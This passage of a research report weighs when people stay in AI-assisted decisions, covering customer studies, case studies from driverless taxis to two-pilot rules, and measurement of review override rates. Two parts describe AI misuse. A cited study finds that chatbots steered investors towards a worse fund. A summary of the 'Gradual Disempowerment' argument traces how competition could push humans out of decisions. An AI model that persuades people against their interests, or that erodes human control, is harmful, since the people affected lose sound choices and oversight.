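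Aversion might also weaken once AI is much better than people. In the 2015 experiments, people's errors were at most about twice as large as the model's, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a big enough gap would probably overcome people's aversion. On the complex cases in the MAI-DxO study, physicians with reference materials were wrong nearly four times as often as the AI. No one has repeated the 2015 experiments with a gap that large and a patient's health at stake.

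In many high-stakes settings, the person who receives the advice doesn't choose whether to use AI. A hospital buys the diagnostic software, and a bank decides how to score its loan applicants. A doctor who dislikes the software can override it if the hospital lets her, but she may not be able to stop the hospital from using it. Her aversion would then affect the accuracy of decisions more than whether the hospital keeps a human involved in making them.

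## Would customers choose and pay for a human decision-maker?

A patient who dislikes her hospital's diagnostic software can't switch it off, but she may be able to go to another hospital. If enough customers will pay for a person to make decisions for them, businesses will have a reason to employ such people no matter how accurate the software becomes.

### The savings-bank experiment

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied customers of one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting them invest in personal loans. Such loans pay well unless the borrower defaults. The researchers trained an AI on more than a million past loans to predict whether a borrower would default, and it was right 73% of the time.

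Twenty-seven experienced bankers then assessed ten loans each, first alone and again after seeing the AI's estimate of the risk. They had the final say and earned money for correct recommendations. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time and were 3 percentage points less accurate overall, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few bankers and only 24 loans, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of accuracy.

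Next, 130 customers at two branches decided whether to invest €100 of the researchers' money in each of ten loans, received advice, and decided again. A lottery paid 20 participants the actual result of one of their decisions. One group got the AI's advice, and another got advice from a banker working with the AI. A third group got the same advice as the second, but the researchers told them only that it came from a banker. The AI alone and the banker with the AI were each right about seven of the ten loans.

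On the four loans where the advice was identical, customers' final decisions matched it 79% of the time if a banker had taken part and 68% of the time if it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers. It was 21 points for the riskier loans and 9 points for the safer ones, though the 9-point gap could be due to chance.

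Customers don't seem to have thought that a banker and an AI together would be more accurate, since they followed the advice about as often when they believed a banker had worked alone. In a follow-up experiment online, 87 people received identical advice and learned it was right about 70% of the time. They still followed it about 7 percentage points more often if a banker had taken part, even though they had expected bankers to be right less often than that.

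Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people feel relying on the adviser. Among people unsure of their own decisions, a banker's involvement increased this trust, and those who felt more of it followed the advice more. But the researchers asked about trust only after participants had decided, so some may have reported trusting the advice because they had just followed it.

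A person can therefore improve customers' decisions while making the advice slightly worse. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and customers are right half the time when they ignore it. If they follow the AI in 68% of cases, they decide correctly 77% of the time. If a banker's involvement raises that share to 79%, they do equally well even if the banker lowers the accuracy of the advice to about 84%. This benefit exists only where customers can ignore the advice, which a loan applicant can't do when a bank uses software to refuse the loan.

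The customers never met the banker. The advice they saw was the recommendation the bankers had given most often for each loan, so a written description of a banker was enough to reassure them. A bank might get the same effect from a banker who approved everything without reading it, at least until customers found out. If the advice were bad, more people would follow it because it had the banker's name on it.

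Today's AI may be able to persuade customers without a banker's help. The bank's AI, from 2021, gave a risk rating and a recommendation but couldn't discuss them. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced it by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade were significantly less effective. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. A bank that wants customers to follow its advice, good or bad, may soon have no commercial reason to involve a banker.

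### What people say they want

In surveys, patients usually say they want a doctor and an AI together. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* reviews nine studies of this question and finds that most patients preferred the combination, though some would trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62% of about 12,700 patients felt positive about hospitals and clinics that use AI to help with diagnosis.

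Some people say they would give up accuracy to deal with a human. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, participants preferred to learn about an operation from a doctor, even if an AI could give them more accurate information. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American study from 2020 in which people trusted doctors more than AI, especially for high-risk diseases. Telling them that the AI was better at diagnosis didn't increase their trust in it.

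Similarly, in a 2024 McKinsey survey cited by IMD, a Swiss business school, almost 80% of affluent households said they would rather pay a premium of at least 0.5% for human financial advice than use a cheaper automated service.

But survey respondents don't have to pay for the option they prefer, and a doctor who uses AI sounds better than either alone. Respondents may not know that doctors often worsen the decisions of an AI that outperforms them. People also can't always recognise the human qualities they say they value. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026) asked 275 Australians to compare a person's and an AI's summaries of the same consultation with a family doctor. About 71% would rather have received the AI's summary, and 62% found it more empathetic or focused on the patient. The AI's summary was also the more popular of the two among those who correctly guessed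 which one it was.

A preference for AI can be just as uninformed. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated accurate AI answers to medical questions as more trustworthy than doctors' answers, and inaccurate AI answers as about equally trustworthy. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom may therefore be satisfied with an answer that a doctor would reject. She also may not prefer the chatbot to a doctor, because her only alternative may have been no advice.

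### Choices with something at stake

Some job applicants faced a more consequential choice in an experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026). A recruitment company randomly gave 70,000 applicants for real jobs a human interviewer, an AI that spoke to them, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025).

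When job applicants could choose between an AI interviewer and a human one, 78% chose the AI, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose it. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly overall, although the AI's voice sounded less natural and about 7% of its interviews had technical problems. Those assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer.

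The AI may have been popular partly because applicants could book its interviews sooner, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian told Poets&Quants for Execs that many candidates, especially women, also felt less judged by the AI.

However, the applicants were choosing only whether a person or a machine would interview them. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision. Some applicants may have been happy to talk to a machine because a person would make the decision.

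Choosing a human can also reveal something about the person who chooses. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on the same experiment, in which employers learn about applicants from the interviewer each applicant picks. If employers use that information, strong applicants gain and weak ones are worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. A similar problem could arise with other decisions. If lenders noticed that people who asked for a human loan officer defaulted more often, they might charge those people more, and borrowers who only wanted to talk to someone would learn not to ask.

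Many investors have already accepted automated advice. Yang and colleagues cite a Vanguard survey suggesting that AI-based services had 23% of the market for financial advice in 2022. Some, such as Wealthfront, are fully automated, while Vanguard's service also offers access to human experts. Automated services usually charge less, so their market share doesn't show how many investors would choose them at the same price.

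Patients who have used medical AI are often satisfied with it. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* reviews studies of AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. In one, 50 of 75 patients were very satisfied with the screening. In another, 12 of 55 would have preferred a person to do it, and half of those 12 gave trust as the reason. Patients in both studies liked getting their results immediately.

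### How much is a human worth?

Researchers can measure how strongly people prefer a human decision-maker by making them trade off that preference against other things they want. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) did this in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, with 802 Australians eligible for screening. At present, two radiologists read each scan and results take about two weeks. Respondents repeatedly chose between two imaginary screening programmes that differed in the AI's role, accuracy and owner, the waiting time, and other features.

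On average, respondents would accept AI in place of one radiologist if their results came 10 days sooner. They would need results 21 days sooner to let AI decide which scans a radiologist should see, and 39 days sooner to accept AI alone. The current wait is only 14 days, so neither the 21-day nor the 39-day reduction is possible.

The study's published estimates can also be used to calculate how much extra accuracy would make up for losing the radiologists. The study presented accuracy to respondents as the share of radiologists that the AI outperforms, which ranged from 75% to 100%. The table shows how many percentage points that share would have to rise to make up for each change from a baseline of two radiologists who can both see the AI's results.

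| Change | All respondents | Accuracy-first group (40%) | AI-averse group (42%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one radiologist | 14 | 10 | 22 |
| AI decides which scans a radiologist sees | 29 | 5 | 73 |
| AI reads every scan alone | 52 | 3 | 156 |

The survey offered a range of only 25 points, so any figure above 25 means that no improvement on offer would be enough. The averages also conceal large differences between groups. The accuracy-first group would accept AI alone for a tiny improvement, while the AI-averse group would refuse it even if it outperformed every radiologist. The remaining 18% objected most strongly to AI owned by an international company. They also appeared to prefer less accurate AI, which suggests that the statistical model fits their answers poorly.

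Ownership mattered to the others too. On average, respondents would wait 28 days longer for their results if that meant the AI was owned by the Australian health department instead of a foreign company that profits from it. People may therefore want a human partly because they want someone on the patient's side, which a publicly owned AI could provide to some extent.

In *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations*, respondents valued a consultation with AI alone at $67 to $158 less than one with a human clinician, depending on the specialty. They valued a consultation with both somewhere in between. Accuracy influenced their choices more than anything else. Knowing more about AI didn't make people more willing to accept it, and the group most averse to AI knew the most about it.

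These amounts are large, but a doctor's time is expensive. Suppose a visit to a doctor costs $150, an AI consultation costs $5, and a patient would pay $100 more to see a human. She will choose the AI if she pays the full price herself. If her insurance leaves her paying only $20 for the doctor, she will choose the doctor, and the insurer will pay the other $130. Demand for human doctors may therefore depend heavily on what insurers cover. Harvard researchers have registered a study, *AI as Doctors*, to measure how much compensation patients would need to accept AI consultations.

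The value people put on human involvement varies widely between settings. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies that used this kind of choice experiment. Chinese tuberculosis patients would pay about $3 more for a service from an AI and a physician than for one from an AI alone, while Australians valued human oversight of AI in radiotherapy at $79. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 settings the studies covered. All the choices were hypothetical, so no one paid for a human or relied on an AI.

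MIT Sloan describes experiments in which most people preferred a human adviser, and would pay more for one, when the human and the AI were about equally competent. They preferred the AI when the researchers portrayed it as more competent, or when asking for help meant revealing something embarrassing. Together with the screening study, these experiments suggest that better AI will win over many customers, but a large minority will still want a human.

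### Imas's relational sector

That minority might grow as people get richer. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas predicts that as AI makes most products cheap, people will spend more of their income in a "relational sector," where a human's involvement is part of what they are buying. He counts teachers, nurses, therapists and craftspeople in this sector.

Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the money they saved on other things, and workers moved to the industries that supplied those things. He cites research by Diego Comin and colleagues that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. Imas expects the next shift to favour human services because rich households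 already spend disproportionately on things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

Imas also argues that the desire for human-made things is hard to satisfy because people want what others can't have. In experiments he ran with Kristóf Madarász, people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that some others, picked at random, couldn't get it. In a later experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid on art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but raised the value of an AI-made print by only 21%. People seemed to see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, even if only one copy existed.

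Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, doubts that the relational sector will take a large share of spending. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Imas, Trammell imagined a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that once horses, yurts and yogurt became plentiful, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still earn a negligible share of income. Imas accepts that this could happen again, and says that economists lack the data to tell whether it will. He wants researchers to measure what people would pay to keep a human in each part of a service.

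### Company, a hearing or a verdict?

Exclusivity is a poor reason to want a human decision. A correct diagnosis is just as useful when a thousand other patients get one too, whereas an art print is worth more to its owner if nobody else has one. Most people with a suspicious lump just want to know whether it is cancer, though a few rich clients may enjoy having a famous surgeon or a private banker.

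The desire for human company is more relevant, but it doesn't require a human decision. In Patel's interview, Imas describes a doctor whose tasks are all automated except for telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them. If patients would pay more to keep her, Imas would count that part of her job as relational. But the AI would make the diagnosis, and she would need neither formal nor real authority over it, so the relational sector could employ many doctors like her without having them make decisions.

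Cheap AI may not easily replace this kind of work. *Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, surveyed 1,989 Americans about five uses of chatbots. Making the chatbot free raised interest sharply, but less for relational uses such as friendship and romance. The researchers suggest that people worry about what using a chatbot for companionship would imply about them, which a lower price can't change. People are unlikely to be as embarrassed about using an AI to read a scan.

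In Imas's arrangement, a human does the talking and a machine makes the decision. The job applicants had the reverse, with a machine interviewing them and a human deciding, and most of those given a choice of interviewer preferred the machine. People may want a human when they need comfort but a machine when they fear being judged. The savings-bank experiment doesn't show which part of the banker's job customers valued, because the banker had the final say but never spoke to them. To find out, researchers would have to vary who talks to the customer independently of who decides, and charge for each.

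Comforting people and deciding their cases are sometimes hard to separate. A tenant who missed her rent while in hospital needs a hearing from someone who can influence the outcome, though that person need not approve every case. A patient, by contrast, makes the final choice about her treatment herself, so she can take comfort from a doctor who has no power over it.

The people who most want a human to hear their case often can't take it elsewhere. A defendant doesn't choose his court, and an applicant for public benefits has only one agency to apply to. They can influence who decides only through politics or the law.

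### Who would still get a human?

Even where customers can choose a human decision-maker, many can't afford one. A fee of 0.5% a year on savings of $1 million is $5,000, which pays for many hours of an adviser's time. On savings of $10,000 it is $50, which may not cover a single hour. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) describes human financial advice as costly and skewed towards the wealthy, and presents AI as a way to offer advice more widely. People with small savings often have to choose between AI alone and no advice.

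If Imas is right, the gap could widen. As machines make other things cheaper, an hour of human attention costs more in comparison. People whose incomes rise with the economy could afford more of it, but people who lose their jobs to AI could not. Imas says his argument fits rich countries best.

Poorer customers wouldn't necessarily get worse decisions. If the AI is better than the adviser in every type of case, a rich client who pays for someone to overrule it may feel more comfortable but get less accurate decisions. But poorer customers would lose out if they ignored good advice because no person vouched for it, or if nobody noticed that their circumstances were unusual. A rich client can also pay someone to argue with a bank or an insurer on her behalf, which is useful even if that person never predicts better than the software.

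Free public services usually offer everyone the same thing, so people who don't want AI involved may stay away. In the Australian survey, the AI-averse group was the least likely to have attended screening before and the most likely to say they would stay away if the programme used AI. Pearce and colleagues predicted that replacing one of the two radiologists with AI would reduce attendance by 5.3% among women who had previously been screened. If those who stayed away had the same risk of cancer as everyone else, the programme would have to find about 5.6% more cancers among the women who still came to find as many in total.

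A screening programme could instead let each woman choose between an AI result in two days and a reading by two radiologists in two weeks. Many in the accuracy-first group would probably take the quick result, which would free radiologists to read scans for the others. But if the programme charged extra for the radiologists, women who distrusted AI and couldn't afford the fee might skip screening.

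## Where have human decision-makers been removed, and where have they stayed?

Companies in some industries have handed decisions to machines, while in other industries people still make the decisions even though machines compared well with them in tests. These cases show which reasons for keeping a person have influenced who decides in practice.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Its service reached 14 American cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it gave about 1.5 million driverless rides that month, according to Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

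Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The fleet now adds 50 million miles a quarter, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) says the company's figures show no loss of this advantage as the fleet grows. Deaths alone are harder to compare because they are rare. There is a little more than one death per 100 million miles driven in the US, so human drivers covering Waymo's yearly distance would have only two or three.

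Waymo needed permission from state regulators to run its driverless taxis, but not from taxi drivers or pedestrians. Passengers consent by ordering a ride. Because there is no driver to blame, Waymo is the obvious company to sue after a crash.

Many passengers have paid more for a driverless ride. When the price-comparison company Obi checked San Francisco fares in 2025, a Waymo ride cost $20.43 on average, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Passengers may have been paying for newer cars or privacy, but the lack of a driver didn't put them off.

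Most of the remaining workers clean, charge and rescue the cars, or respond remotely when a car's software requests guidance. Waymo said in early 2026 that about 70 of these remote assistants were on duty at any time, for about 3,000 cars. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis that found human drivers in Los Angeles have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived, though other changes in the market could also have contributed. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, so removing the driver hasn't made every mile profitable.

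### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything wrong, so doctors recommend regular screening. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for this damage and gives a result without a doctor reading them. In the trial behind that decision, the software detected 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 91% of the others. The trial compared the software with a specialist reading centre, so it didn't show whether an ordinary eye doctor would have done better or worse.

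The software may screen only adults with no previous diagnosis of the disease, as Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. It needs two sharp photographs of the back of the eye, and if glare or poor focus spoils them, it must stop and refer the patient to a professional. The developer, Digital Diagnostics, promises to reimburse a clinic for damages from a wrong result if the clinic followed the rules for using the software.

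Convenience seems to matter a lot to patients. In a 2024 trial with 164 young people, everyone offered AI screening at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. Specialists still examine and treat the patients the software refers. The buyers are often primary care clinics with no eye specialists, so nobody there loses work.

### Card payments and small loans

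When someone pays by card, software decides within a fraction of a second whether the payment looks fraudulent. Visa alone handles hundreds of millions of payments a day, so banks could not have people check each one, however accurate they were. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card payments to $50, which leaves the bank or the shop with most of the loss. If the software blocks a genuine payment, the customer can usually confirm it by text message and try again. Human analysts still investigate disputes and look for new kinds of fraud.

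Small loans take longer to assess, and people used to do it. Upstart, an American lending platform, says about nine in ten of its loans now involve no human work on the lender's side. Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams studied a randomised experiment in car lending and found that an algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit than those of human underwriters, with 6.8% fewer defaults. The lender loses money when it approves a bad loan, so it has good reason to use whichever method is more accurate. It bears much less of the cost of refusing a good borrower, which may be why lawmakers have concentrated on refusals. The remaining staff deal with appeals and with applicants whose income or identity the software can't verify.

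### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which both sides agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI summarises their claims, lets them correct the summary, and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and issues the final decision.

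The name is misleading because a person keeps formal authority over every award. A likely reason is that the award has to survive a challenge from the losing side, in court and sometimes abroad. French law, for example, allows only humans to arbitrate domestic disputes. Fear of lawsuits probably matters less, since American law generally protects arbitrators from being sued over their decisions. The arbitrator still spends less time on each case, and her real authority depends on how often she changes the draft.

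### Why hospitals still hire radiologists

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. A year later, an AI model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But in 2025, according to Mousa, American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by about 36% over the same period, so the real increase was about 9%.

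Mousa gives three explanations. The first is that the models did worse in hospitals than on tests. Most looked for a single condition in a single type of scan, and accuracy could fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose images the developer hadn't used. One radiologist told her about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

Law and insurance are the second explanation. The FDA sets a higher standard for software that works without a doctor, including proof that it will reject scans it can't handle. Malpractice insurers often cover only diagnoses that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion." A hospital that let software sign reports might itself have to pay for the software's mistakes.

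Third, radiologists do more than read scans. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time reading scans and much of the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI halved the time spent reading, each radiologist could handle about 22% more patients, so hospitals would still need as many radiologists if demand grew by the same amount. If AI did all the reading, demand would have to grow by about 56% to keep them all employed. Demand would have to grow much more to keep all the radiologists who work remotely and do little except read scans.

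Demand has grown that much before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one Canadian hospital's radiologists became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Faster results encouraged doctors to order more scans, and the number per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Mousa says no radiologists lost their jobs.

About half of American radiologists now use AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* says they use it to decide which scans to read first, sharpen images and summarise reports. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists," but AuntMinnie's article disputes this.

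Mousa's first explanation is probably the weakest now, because it describes narrow models, and newer ones can handle many kinds of scan and question. The other two don't depend on accuracy in the same way. Garicano similarly argues that the problem in radiology is managing a patient rather than classifying an image, and that much of the value comes from communication and responsibility.

### One reader instead of two

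In 2023, a Stockholm hospital began using AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read each breast screening scan, and kept the other. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every scan. Researchers at the hospital had first compared this with one radiologist plus AI on 55,581 women. The radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, and the two radiologists found 250.

Another Swedish trial, with more than 100,000 women, used AI to decide which scans needed two readers and which needed only one. This approach found 29% more cancers than standard double reading and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. In results published in 2026, the AI group had no more cancers appearing between screenings than the double-reading group.

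In both arrangements, a radiologist still reads every scan and radiologists decide which women to call back for more tests, so legal responsibility does not move. The screening programme decides whether to switch methods, and women can't choose between the two. Radiologists can spend the time they save on suspicious scans and biopsies, which is attractive where there are too few radiologists.

An earlier generation of software for reading mammograms did much worse in the United States. American clinics normally have one person read each mammogram, and the software assisted that reader rather than replacing anyone. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began paying extra for it in 2001, and by 2010 clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 43 clinics in which the seven that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer.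 Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. Clinics earned more by using the software, so its widespread use was poor evidence that it worked.

### The second airline pilot

Autopilot already flies airliners for most of a journey, but European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a single pilot may fly commercially on instruments or at night only in turboprops with at most nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone at cruising height while the other sleeps.

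Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed this idea for EASA in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drawing partly on experiments in flight simulators. They found several jobs that the second pilot does and existing technology doesn't do as well:

- Noticing that the other pilot is ill. A colleague took about 90 seconds on average in one simulation. Sensors were less reliable, especially when a pilot was only partly incapacitated.
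- Taking over quickly. A pilot who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes.
- Catching mistakes. In one simulated flight, the lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport for an emergency diversion, and corrected it only after the other pilot came back.

The lone pilot would also be on duty for about two and a half hours without a toilet break, while healthy pilots average little more than two hours between breaks. Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently show that the arrangement was as safe as having two pilots. They expected little economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

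EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. It then redirected the project towards "smart cockpits" that help two pilots, but EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) lists even that work as on hold. EASA says that new cockpit technology must first prove its safety benefit on normal two-pilot flights. The agency is still preparing for more AI in aviation, and Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that it was moving towards separate requirements for different uses of AI.

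Pilots' unions credit their own lobbying for preserving the two-pilot standard. Writing for the largest pilots' union in *RCO Update*, Francis (2025) says that 190 members of the US House and 35 senators signed letters supporting the standard. The union is an interested party, but the European study gives a separate safety reason for the same rule. Unions haven't always prevented smaller crews. Airliners once carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. American pilots dropped their demand for a third crew member after a presidential task force declared two-person crews safe in 1981.

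### The Sedasys machine

Sedasys, made by Johnson & Johnson, gave patients the sedative propofol during a colonoscopy. It monitored their breathing and oxygen, prompted them to squeeze a handset to show they were awake enough, and reduced the dose if they didn't respond. In a trial with 1,000 patients, those on Sedasys had fewer problems with low blood oxygen than those given the usual sedatives by a doctor or nurse. The trial did not compare the machine with an anaesthetist giving propofol.

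The FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010 and approved it in 2013, after opposition from anaesthetists. The agency limited the machine to healthy adults and required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available for emergencies. News reports put its cost at about $150 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthetist. But few hospitals bought it, so Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in 2016.

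The failure of Sedasys, a sedation machine, is weak evidence that patients wanted a human. Its low price may have saved little for the people choosing whether to use it. Insurers often paid anaesthetists separately, while hospitals had to pay for the machine themselves, and patients with good insurance saved little or nothing. Sedasys also gave only light to moderate sedation, and some doctors and patients preferred the deeper sedation an anaesthetist could provide.

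### What separates the two groups

| Case | Compared with people | Who had to consent | Who bears liability | What customers did | Where people work now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Far fewer serious crashes | State regulators and passengers | Mainly the operator | Often paid more | Remote help and maintenance |
| Diabetic eye screening | Close to a specialist reading centre | FDA and clinics | Developer, if the clinic follows the rules | Completed more screening | Treatment and unclear cases |
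| Card fraud and small loans | Much faster; more profitable in one loan experiment | Banks and lenders, within the law | Mostly banks, shops and lenders | Mostly accepted it | Disputes, appeals and new fraud |
| AI arbitration | No good public comparison | Both parties | Arbitrators largely immune | Must opt in | Reviewing and issuing awards |
| Radiology | Better on many tests, often worse in hospitals | FDA, hospitals and insurers | Doctors and hospitals | Rarely had a choice | Reading, advising and supervising |
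| Breast screening | As good or better with one reader | Screening programmes | Programme and radiologists | Rarely had a choice | One reading, callbacks and biopsies |
| Airline cockpit | Equal safety not shown | Aviation regulators | Mainly airlines | No reduced-crew flights to choose | Two pilots at the controls |
| Sedasys | Fewer oxygen problems than usual sedation | FDA and hospitals | Hospitals, doctors and manufacturer | Few hospitals bought it | Anaesthetists and nurses give sedatives |

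Neither accuracy nor the stakes neatly explains where people have been removed and where they have stayed. Sedasys did well in its trial but is no longer sold, while the eye software spread without proof that it was better than a typical eye doctor. Driverless taxis carry passengers even though their mistakes can kill people.

The clearest pattern is that machines have replaced people where someone could use the machine without those people's cooperation and was willing to pay for its mistakes. Waymo owns its cars, and lenders own the money they lend. The developer of the eye software sells to clinics and protects them from some claims. By contrast, Sedasys still needed an anaesthesia professional nearby, and a hospital that replaced its radiologists would risk losing its insurance cover. Breast screening is an intermediate case, because a programme can drop one reader and still have another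 to take responsibility. Utah's prescribing pilots also fit the pattern, since the state went ahead over the medical board's objections and the company had insurance.

Another difference is whether there is a safe fallback when the machine can't handle a situation. A driverless car can usually pull over, the eye software can refer the patient, and a bank can ask the customer to confirm a payment. But an aircraft has to keep flying while the second pilot wakes up, and a sedated patient who stops breathing needs help within minutes. This doesn't explain why radiologists have stayed, since most scans could wait for a person to read them.

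Eight cases are too few to settle which factors matter. An irrelevant factor present in four of the eight would have about a 3% chance of perfectly separating the four cases where people were removed from the four where they stayed, and someone who tried 20 such factors would have about a 44% chance of finding at least one that did. The arbitration case also arguably belongs with the cases where people stayed, which leaves only three clear removals. The factors also overlap, since regulators may permit a machine because its owner accepts liability, or an owner may accept liability because the machine is safe.

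### Does competition push people out?

Waymo could take work from human drivers in Los Angeles without their agreement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that similar competitive pressure could gradually remove people from decisions throughout society. Companies and governments have served human interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, organisations that keep people lose ground to those that replace them.

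The losses can then spread from one part of society to another. A company that no longer needs workers has less reason to listen to them and can use its profits to lobby for weaker rules. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without hostile AI or any single breakthrough, and could end in an existential catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

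Competition can remove human decision-makers even when nobody wants that result. In a simple example, two banks each earn 10 if both keep human loan reviewers. If one drops its reviewers and cuts its prices, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both drop them, customers lose trust in both banks, and each earns 8. Each bank earns more by dropping its reviewers whatever the other does, so both drop them and earn 8 instead of 10.

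A rule requiring both banks to keep reviewers solves this problem, because neither loses customers to a cheaper rival and both are better off. The two-pilot rule works similarly. No airline can undercut the others by flying with one pilot, and all of them can pass the cost of the second pilot on to passengers. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for regulation and international coordination, so the disagreement is mainly about how likely such rules are to last.

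Aviation is an unusually favourable case for rules that require human decision-makers, because countries can refuse to let unsafe foreign aircraft land and regulators can easily count the pilots in a cockpit. A bank can't as easily tell whether a foreign rival's reviewers read what they are reviewing, and armies at war have no regulator above them. Even in aviation, rules need enforcement. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US regulator withdrew permission for some Cessna Citation jets to fly with one pilot, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old conditions.

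Nobody has yet shown that a machine can safely replace the second pilot. If someone did, manufacturers and airlines would have a much better argument for changing the two-pilot rule. Manufacturers are still proposing smaller crews, with support from some airlines, according to *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* by the International Transport Workers' Federation, which joined the pilots' campaign in December 2026. Even if the rule survives, the second pilot could lose real authority, because the rule requires someone to sit at the controls but doesn't limit how much of the flying the automation may do.

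## When a person signs off, how often do they change the outcome?

A rule can keep a second pilot in the cockpit or a doctor's signature on a treatment plan without ensuring that the pilot or the doctor affects the outcome. An organisation has to measure its reviewers' work to find out whether they do.

### How to measure a review

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the AI's recommendations that a reviewer changes. A low rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping. If an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who corrects all 10 and changes nothing else has an override rate of 1%. A reviewer who changes 10 decisions at random has the same rate but does harm.

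An override rate is more informative alongside the AI's error rate. Each override corrects at most one error, so the override rate divided by the error rate gives the largest share of errors that reviewers could have corrected. If 20% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 1% of all recommendations, they have corrected at most one error in 20.

Time per case is also easy to record. A very short time can show that nobody reviewed the case, but a long time doesn't prove a review took place, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

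The best evidence is the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch and the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. These are harder to measure because someone has to know which outputs were wrong. An organisation can wait for the outcomes, ask independent experts to judge a sample, or plant errors. Airports use the last method, inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to see whether the screeners notice.

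### Experiments with wrong advice

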